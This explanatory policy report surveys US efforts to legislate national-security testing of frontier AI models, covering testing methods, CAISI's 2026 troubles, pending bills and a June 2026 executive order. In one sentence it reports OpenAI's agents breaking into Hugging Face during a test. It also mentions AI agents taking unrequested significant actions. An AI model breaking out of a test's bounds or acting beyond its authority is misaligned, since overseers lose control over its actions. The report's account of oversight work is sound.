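# Legislating national-security testing of commercial frontier AI models in the United States

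## What national-security testing of an AI model involves and who would do it

National-security testing of an AI model checks, usually before the model's public release, whether it would materially help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The tests apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Private companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build and sell these models, and the US government has mostly tested them under voluntary agreements with the companies. Since 2024 members of Congress have introduced several bills that would write such testing into law, some of which would impose duties on developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that kept testing voluntary. The proposals differ over which agency should do the testing,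 how much of it should be secret and, most of all, whether a company can refuse.

### What the tests measure

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as helping "materially", since even a chemistry textbook or a search engine helps a poisoner a little. Testers therefore look for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

A controlled trial measures uplift most directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of seven AI companies, describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the gap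 between the groups' scores is the uplift. With so few people, one or two unusually able participants can shift the result a good deal, and a written plan is still some way from a working weapon. Anthropic was the only one of the seven companies for which the institute listed such a trial.

More often, testers give the model tasks that an attacker would have to perform and compare its score with that of people of known skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute grades cyber tasks this way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models went from completing apprentice-level tasks (less than a year of experience) in 2023 to completing some expert-level ones (typically more than ten years) in 2025, and that they now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Such scores measure what a model can do, but how much a malicious user would gain from it is still a judgement,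 and someone has to decide how much is too much. Developers currently set these thresholds themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones.

### One test, step by step

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department unit since renamed CAISI) and its British counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The model is long out of date, but their unusually detailed public account (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) still shows what such a government test involves.

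Testing begins with access to the model. The testers had the model for a limited period and could only send it text and receive text back through an interface. This is the lightest form of access, and it can lead testers to miss dangerous capabilities. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, so a model may refuse to share knowledge that a more skilled user could extract. Developers therefore often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the standards agency that houses CAISI. Such versions can also be products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two as one model in two configurations; Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in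 biology and cybersecurity.

The deepest form of access is to the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. An agency that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot see the test questions. But the agency's copy could also be stolen.

The 2024 test covered biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. According to NIST's summary, a similar test of OpenAI's o1 model did not cover safeguards. For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent, a program that acts in a series of steps. Their software sent the model a description of the task, the available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command inside an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent the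 updated record back to the model. This cycle repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of time. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for cyber tasks only, Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

The testers first tried a development set of tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for faults in their own setup that might make the model look weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and environments before running the full set, because a badly built test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Where a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked, they scored the model by "Pass@N", the fraction of tasks it solved at least once in *N* attempts, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

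In biology, the US testers compared the model with PhD-level experts on part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical research. Without tools, the model scored well below the experts in every category except reading data tables. With tools, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The result depended on whether the model had tools, which is a reason for caution about any test that a company or agency sums up in one figure.

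The testers also ran the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already on the market. If those models could do a task equally well, releasing the new one would add little to the danger. The comparison was rough because the testers had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models and didn't account for differences in cost.

The scores were uncertain because the testers used few tasks. For each average, they reported a standard error, *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *N* is the number of tasks. If a model solves about half of 25 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is roughly 0.5/5, or ten percentage points. A law that made release depend on a fixed score threshold would have to account for errors of that size.

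The last step is to report the results. The two institutes gave their initial findings to Anthropic before the release and later published a long technical document. They warned readers not to take it as a verdict on whether the model was safe or fit to release, and said that users with more time would probably find better ways to draw out its abilities and get around its safeguards. This disclaimer matters for the bills because an agency that must clear a model for release would have to give that verdict, which an agency that only measures can leave to someone else. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), reported in November that CAISI had since stopped publishing its research.

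### Why part of the testing is secret

Testers can keep some information secret without classifying it. If a question and its answer are on the internet, a model may have memorized them in training, so they keep some tasks private. The British institute also withheld its 2024 biology findings. Classification is stricter because it makes disclosure unlawful and limits the work to people with clearances working in approved facilities.

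Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a subject on which a private company cannot properly test a model by itself. To judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, the tester has to know the correct answer, which the government keeps secret. A test question can also reveal which technical problem matters, and a published score could confirm to outsiders that a particular answer was right.

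Anthropic has described working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons program, to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA staff probed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They then listed warning signs that separate these conversations from ordinary ones about reactors or medicine, and wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations, and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts because it could not show the government its users' real ones. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in that set and raised no false alarms. In real use, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic got a usable defense without learning the secrets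 behind it, but it cannot independently check what the list leaves out.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. If it knew of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, asking a model to find that flaw would be an excellent test of the model's cyber abilities. But publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers, and typing it into a developer's ordinary interface would leave a copy on a private company's servers. A test modeled on a foreign hacking unit's methods would need the same secrecy, because it could show that unit how closely the NSA had been watching it.

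Classification also limits who can do the testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sponsored one of the mandatory bills, says outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His argument is strong on the nuclear questions. But much of biology and cybersecurity is open knowledge, and the 2024 test shows how much an agency can do with public material.

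### The three candidate testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its expertise is in measurement, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial models. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which specialists from other agencies take part.

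CAISI formally answers to the Commerce Department, but the line of authority has become less clear in practice. In October 2026 Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A month later PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), carried an Associated Press story that the White House connection was raising concerns about CAISI's independence.

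The NSA, part of the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), has had an AI Security Center since September 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the agency's director, announcing the center, presented it as a focal point for using foreign intelligence and a way to stop foreign actors from stealing American AI. The NSA's strength is knowing how real attackers work. But the center, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, has a different job from judging whether a commercial chatbot would help a stranger build a weapon. According to its NSA page, its mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industry.

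The third candidate is the Energy Department, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories, which hold classified knowledge of how nuclear weapons work. The NNSA's Wendin Smith told Axios that this expertise made the agency uniquely suited to such evaluations (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

Two of the three have changed their names. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Earlier laws and agreements still use the older names.

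### How Congress would assign the work

Congress normally needs two kinds of law to get an agency to do something new. An authorization creates a program or sets out what an agency may or must do, and often names a sum for it. An appropriation allows the agency to draw money from the Treasury. For example, a recent law on investment in China authorizes $150 million a year for two years (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*), but that money can't be spent until Congress appropriates it. Similarly, if an authorization ordered the NSA to test every frontier model, the agency would have to find the staff and computers within its existing budget unless Congress appropriated more.

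The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, is the most important authorization for AI. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, which makes it a dependable vehicle for proposals that would fail as separate bills. It often includes the intelligence authorization act, the equivalent law for the spy agencies. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the NDAA, according to Kraus, who adds that provisions buried in 1,259 pages may attract less notice. Using the NDAA also affects which agency would do the testing, because the armed services and intelligence committees that write these bills oversee the NSA, not the Commerce Department.

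So far, legislation has dealt more with the government's own use of AI than with companies' products. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a policy on the security of AI inside the Defense Department, a team to assess the models the department uses, and testing standards for the intelligence agencies. Section 224, one of the provisions that Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) highlights, allows new research institutes to build test beds for evaluating defense AI before deployment. None of these provisions requires a company to hand over a model that it plans to sell to the public.

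### A scale from consent to approval

Words such as "testing program" and "review" can cover very different legal duties. Four positions separate them:

- **Consent:** an agency may test a model if the developer agrees.
- **Offer:** an agency must make testing available, and the developer may decline.
- **Submit:** a developer must give the government its model, or information about it.
- **Await or obey:** a developer must hold back its model until a review ends, or do what the reviewers decide.

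If the law only requires an agency to offer testing, a company can decline without breaking the law. The June 2026 executive order takes this voluntary approach. It directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. A law that requires developers to submit their models for testing would place the legal duty on them but still let them decide whether to release.

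A law could make a company wait for a government review without making it follow the reviewers' instructions. Mandatory instructions are the heavier burden because they could keep a product off the market, whereas a 30-day wait only delays it. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act combines the two requirements. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.

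Some cases only partly fit the scale. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 Commerce Department letter that required Anthropic to obtain export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models. The licenses are a form of approval, but they govern exports and involve no set test. The older precedents, from patents to encryption, likewise involve reviewing a technology rather than testing a model.

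| Case | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Consent |
| NSA center in intelligence and defense bills | Consent or offer, depending on the text |
| Bills for voluntary testing at Energy Department laboratories | Consent or offer, depending on the bill |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Offer |
| Reporting order of 2023 under the Defense Production Act | Submit (information only) |
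| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Submit (no release without taking part) |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 | Await or obey |
| American AI Security Act of 2026 | Await or obey |
| Export-license letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Await or obey (exports only) |
| Secrecy orders on patents; controls on private nuclear technology | Await or obey |
| Export review of encryption | Await or obey (exports only) |

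## Testing by agreement at the Commerce Department

CAISI is the main federal body that tests commercial models before release, and it can do so only when the developer consents. Congress did not create it by statute, and no law requires companies to work with it. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 of these voluntary evaluations. Later that year it lost its director and stopped publishing its results, and by then several members of Congress wanted to establish the center in law.

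### The agreements

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring the models' abilities and reducing the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to each company.

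The U.S. AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. If OpenAI had released a model without showing it to the institute first, the institute could have complained but not sued. The agreements also gave the institute no say over releases, so Anthropic could have sold a model even after the institute told it the model was dangerous.

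Two months later, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024 divided this testing among three departments, roughly according to how secret it was. The Commerce Department was to be the developers' primary point of contact and facilitate "voluntary unclassified" testing before deployment, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to pursue preliminary testing of at least two frontier models. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a capability for rapid classified testing, which the law firm DLA Piper (2024) lists among the measures against offensive cyber threats. The Energy Department, working with the NNSA, was to develop the ability to test models systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S.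 National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*.

All of these tasks fell to agencies. A president can direct his own departments by memorandum, but a memorandum alone does not bind private companies, so even the classified testing depended on developers' willingness to supply their models.

The institute also needed a way to bring in the other departments' specialists, since a small measurement office can't employ experts on warheads, pathogens and foreign hackers all at once. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

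- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's own digital and AI office;
- the Energy Department, with ten of the national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, whose agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) defends civilian networks;
- the National Institutes of Health.

Members lend staff and equipment, design new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The subjects include critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The arrangement appeals to developers because they can deal with one office, through which specialist agencies can join a test without each negotiating its own access.

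On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had already renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The 2024 announcement was about safety research, but NIST presented the 2026 agreements as a matter of national security and said they would help the government understand, among other things, "the state of international AI competition."

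The new agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Biden's memorandum had given Commerce a role only in unclassified testing. To keep the test questions secret, either the government has to receive the model weights or the developer has to run the model on a system approved for classified information. The administration has not said publicly which arrangement the companies accepted. It disclosed neither the details of the agreements nor any controls it might impose based on the results, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

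NIST reported a total of more than 40 evaluations but did not list them. It said that some of the models were state-of-the-art and still unreleased. However, the agreements also cover assessments after release, so the evaluations were not necessarily all pre-deployment tests. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the testing focuses on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. There is no public information on how many models did badly or whether any developer changed or delayed a product as a result.

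### What happened to the center in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and the administration's antipathy toward that company was part of the reason, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him and was in charge when CAISI announced the May agreements.

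A few days after that announcement, CAISI deleted it from its website. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, published by CNN in late August, that the White House prompted the deletion by telling CAISI that the text would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. The text is still available in an email bulletin that NIST had already sent. The deletion did not end the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that the testing was continuing.

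Trump signed the order in early June. The following week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order (the Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The *Journal*'s sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security considerations more weight. Some other officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's power, and White House adviser David Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process would slow deployment no matter who ran it.

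The presidential memorandum behind CAISI's role also seems to have been replaced. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden-era directive. The *Journal* noted that a White House national-security memo that month had a section on AI threats that named security officials but not CAISI. If these are the same document, as the timing suggests, CAISI's position as the developers' main contact now rests on the Commerce Secretary's own designation, which he or a successor could withdraw.

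Accounts differ on how far the restrictions went. In June, the *Journal*'s sources said CAISI was still coordinating with other agencies, but in August, CNN's sources said the White House had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of even interagency meetings. CNN's version would be more damaging, because CAISI is supposed to run TRAINS, an interagency body. Gold also reports that some officials wanted to route the testing through the NSA, while others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

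CAISI had little influence even inside its own department. When Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, Fall reportedly received a technical briefing, and his office seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. But Transformer concludes that those evaluations barely affected the decision, which came out of a contest among senior White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. No one in the government was legally required to consider the results.

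Fall resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why the center had no permanent director. By November the center was informally reporting to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

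The center (now CAISSI) still publishes some guidance. On October 16 it joined the NSA's security center and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices are general and include no test results for any particular model. The White House has meanwhile encouraged companies to hire their own evaluators. In December, companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn had already asked, in the Associated Press story, what role was left for government testing if the largest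 companies relied on their own evaluators.

So as 2026 ends the center still exists, but it has no permanent director and publishes no assessments of American companies' models.

### Money and staff compared with Britain

CAISI has a staff of roughly 30. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for it, and a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, brings its current annual funding to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press puts it at about eight times, because it counts only CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

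OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute has been better at testing. The evidence is suggestive, but CAISI may have given its findings to the companies privately or kept them in classified channels, and the White House had by then told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

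The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either. Its influence comes partly from its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This complicates the worry about CAISI's closeness to the White House, since the better-regarded British institute is also close to its head of government. Unlike CAISI's, though, its findings still become public, at least through the companies' own documents.

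Whether the testing should stay at Commerce depends on more than funding. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that some risks are hard for anyone but the government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. To test for this, the center needs staff with security clearances and cooperation from the agencies that hold the classified information.

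### H.R. 9363

The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would write the center into law for a limited time. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House Task Force on AI, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties. A complete replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), followed four days later.

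This text would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. (The clerical line at the end still uses the old name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The director would have to set up a process for voluntary agreements with "covered entities" for "classified or unclassified evaluations, as appropriate". The tests would cover risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This arrangement is closer to consent than to approval, because companies can choose not to apply and nothing in the text obliges the director to accept every company that does.

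A covered entity is any organization or consortium with "a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" a covered AI system. The definition includes private testing firms and universities as well as developers. Foreign entities also qualify, but those located in a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, cannot use the process for voluntary agreements. The bill gives the director 180 days to publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system" based on characteristics and capabilities, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA. It sets no fixed threshold of computing power or revenue. That gap would be a serious problem in a mandatory law, because a company could not tell from the statute whether it applied. It matters less here because the agreements are voluntary, though they cannot properly begin until the director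 has decided what they cover.

A separate clause directs the center to evaluate covered systems developed in the United States or in a foreign adversary, and any other relevant system the director chooses. This clause does not mention the developer's agreement, so the center could test a model already on the market, including a Chinese one, without asking the developer. The clause gives the center no power to demand an unreleased model, so testing before release still requires a voluntary agreement.

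The confidentiality rules give developers the strongest reason to sign. Information that a covered entity gives the director would be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could not make it public without the entity's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". Read literally, that last protection is so broad that if a developer told the center its new model could plan a serious cyberattack, the Commerce Department could not rely on the disclosure to require an export license for the model. The department could still act on what it learned elsewhere. The bill leaves unclear whether the center's own test results count as information that the company "provided". If they do, the government could find a grave danger through its own testing and be barred from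 using that finding to regulate the developer.

A protection of this kind is reasonable because few companies would volunteer their most dangerous models, with the safeguards removed, to an agency that might pass the evidence to a regulator. But it also widens the gap between testing and decision-making that appeared in June, when CAISI tested a model and other people decided what to do about it.

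The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Transformer reported that some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but that a House rule stopped them by barring bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts at pay rates up to the vice president's salary. The section would expire five years after enactment.

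The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that the committee adopted the substitute by voice vote, along with further amendments from Representatives Bill Foster and Valerie Foushee. The text sent to the House therefore differs somewhat from the June 22 version. The committee then reported the bill favorably by 29 votes to 0, but the unanimous vote does not guarantee that the bill will become law. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* reports that the committee approved a bill to create a similar center in 2024. Two years later, Congress had still not authorized the center. None of the AI bills that the committee cleared in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

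### What the statute would change

One way to judge the bill is to ask which of the events of 2026 it would have prevented.

The bill would not have protected Burns, because the Secretary would appoint the director and the text sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The White House could still have had the May announcement taken down, since the bill does not require the center to announce its agreements. The bill also would not have ensured that the public reports continued. The director "may" publish evaluations if he thinks it appropriate, so a director under pressure could always decide against publishing.

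The bill would have made it harder to shut the center out of meetings. The director "shall be included" in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If CNN's account of the ban on interagency meetings is right, the bill would have made at least part of that ban unlawful. The center would also have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and members of the intelligence community, a list close to the membership of the TRAINS taskforce, which the bill does not mention.

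The bill would also make the center harder to close. Lutnick was able to rename and redirect the AI Safety Institute in 2025 because no law defined its purpose. A future secretary could not close the new center until the section expired or Congress repealed it. The secretary could still neglect the center, and Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million.

Some of the changes require a statute. A memorandum between CAISI and OpenAI cannot create a new exemption from the Freedom of Information Act or stop a state attorney general from using what OpenAI disclosed. Both changes mostly benefit the companies. The public mainly gains stability, plus an annual report to Congress on the center's budget, staffing gaps and goals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could go on doing roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a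 little bit more."

### Private auditors instead of government testers

The Great American AI Act would go further. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft, which they had not formally introduced. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would put CAISI into statute. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, which would bring the center's funding slightly above the British institute's apparent budget. The center could also charge fees to large developers and their auditors.

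The new legal duties in the draft concern private auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. By the time it deployed a new frontier model, it would have to publish a report on the model's risks and its response to them. It would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI, and give it sufficient access to company materials. The auditor would check whether the plan was good enough and whether the developer was following it, and report to CAISI. Serious incidents would have to be reported to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines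 could reach $1 million a day.

A developer could not lawfully refuse any of this, which is a large step from a voluntary agreement. The law would require an audit of the company's safety plan, twice a year according to Lau and colleagues, but not a government test of each model before release. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would keep evaluating models, but the summary describes no requirement that developers provide them. CAISI's new power would be over the auditors, whose licenses it could revoke if they lost their independence or used obsolete methods.

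Nothing in the summary would give private auditors the clearances that Gottheimer says they lack. An auditor could check that a developer had looked for nuclear-weapons risks, but it would need the Energy Department or another cleared tester to judge the model's answers. (The draft does include a testbed program with the national laboratories, separate from the audits.)

The draft ran into trouble mainly because it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer judged in July that this left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its authors then split it so each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan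 AI oversight bill introduced in House*. These developers would also have to plan for severe risks and report safety incidents. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for a September markup and new language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in committee in mid-September. Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the package could form a single bill eligible for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. If that bill also included H.R. 9363, large developers would have to admit a private auditor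 but could still refuse the government's own testers.

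## The June 2026 executive order and the NSA's classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the government a second way to see commercial models before release, separate from CAISI's agreements. The NSA director makes the central decision in this process. The order places no duty on developers. Almost everything that concerns them is in section 3, which takes up less than a page of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

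### How section 3 works

Three officials had 60 days to build the system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who would act through NIST. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, therefore had an advisory role but no authority to decide.

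Their first task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests that measures AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order says the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the War Department. Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but most accounts, including Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, describe the director as also deciding which individual models cross it. The order does not require the director to consult Commerce or Treasury.

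The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The scope is narrow because Anthropic's Mythos Preview prompted the order. In April, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware. For biological, chemical and nuclear risks, the order adds nothing to CAISI's agreements and the developers' own arrangements with the Energy Department.

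A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to let the partners strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before attackers can use the same model.

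The 30-day period in the order ends when the model goes to the partners, although news reports often described it as a period before public release. If a developer gave its partners a two-month head start, the government's period could end two months before public release. The order also doesn't require officials to use their access for any particular test, report or recommendation. Elsewhere it directs CISA to help agencies, local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain covered models to defend their own networks, so the government may use these models as well as review them.

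The provision on trusted partners gives officials a say in who gets access to a model, which Anthropic had been deciding alone. The company had limited Mythos to a small group that included big technology companies and banks, and on the day of the signing it said it had added another 150 organizations, according to Fortune (2026). The order doesn't set criteria for partners or specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

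Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This means an agency cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, which is weaker than the prohibition Defense One describes. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers that same month, when it required export licenses for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The disclaimer also does not bind Congress, which could still pass a mandatory NSA review such as the one in the American AI Security Act.

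Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Section 3 promises developers "appropriate" protection for confidential information and intellectual property, but a company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order. It would need to rely on a separate agreement with the government or another law.

### From 90 days to 30

The administration had considered a much stronger role for itself. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the White House was weighing an order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. According to Tom's Hardware, one early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory. Some officials preferred to let the government see new models first but not block them, and the final order is close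 to that position. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited reporting that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the vetting.

By May 21, when Trump was due to sign it, the draft order was voluntary and allowed up to 90 days of government access. He rejected it hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

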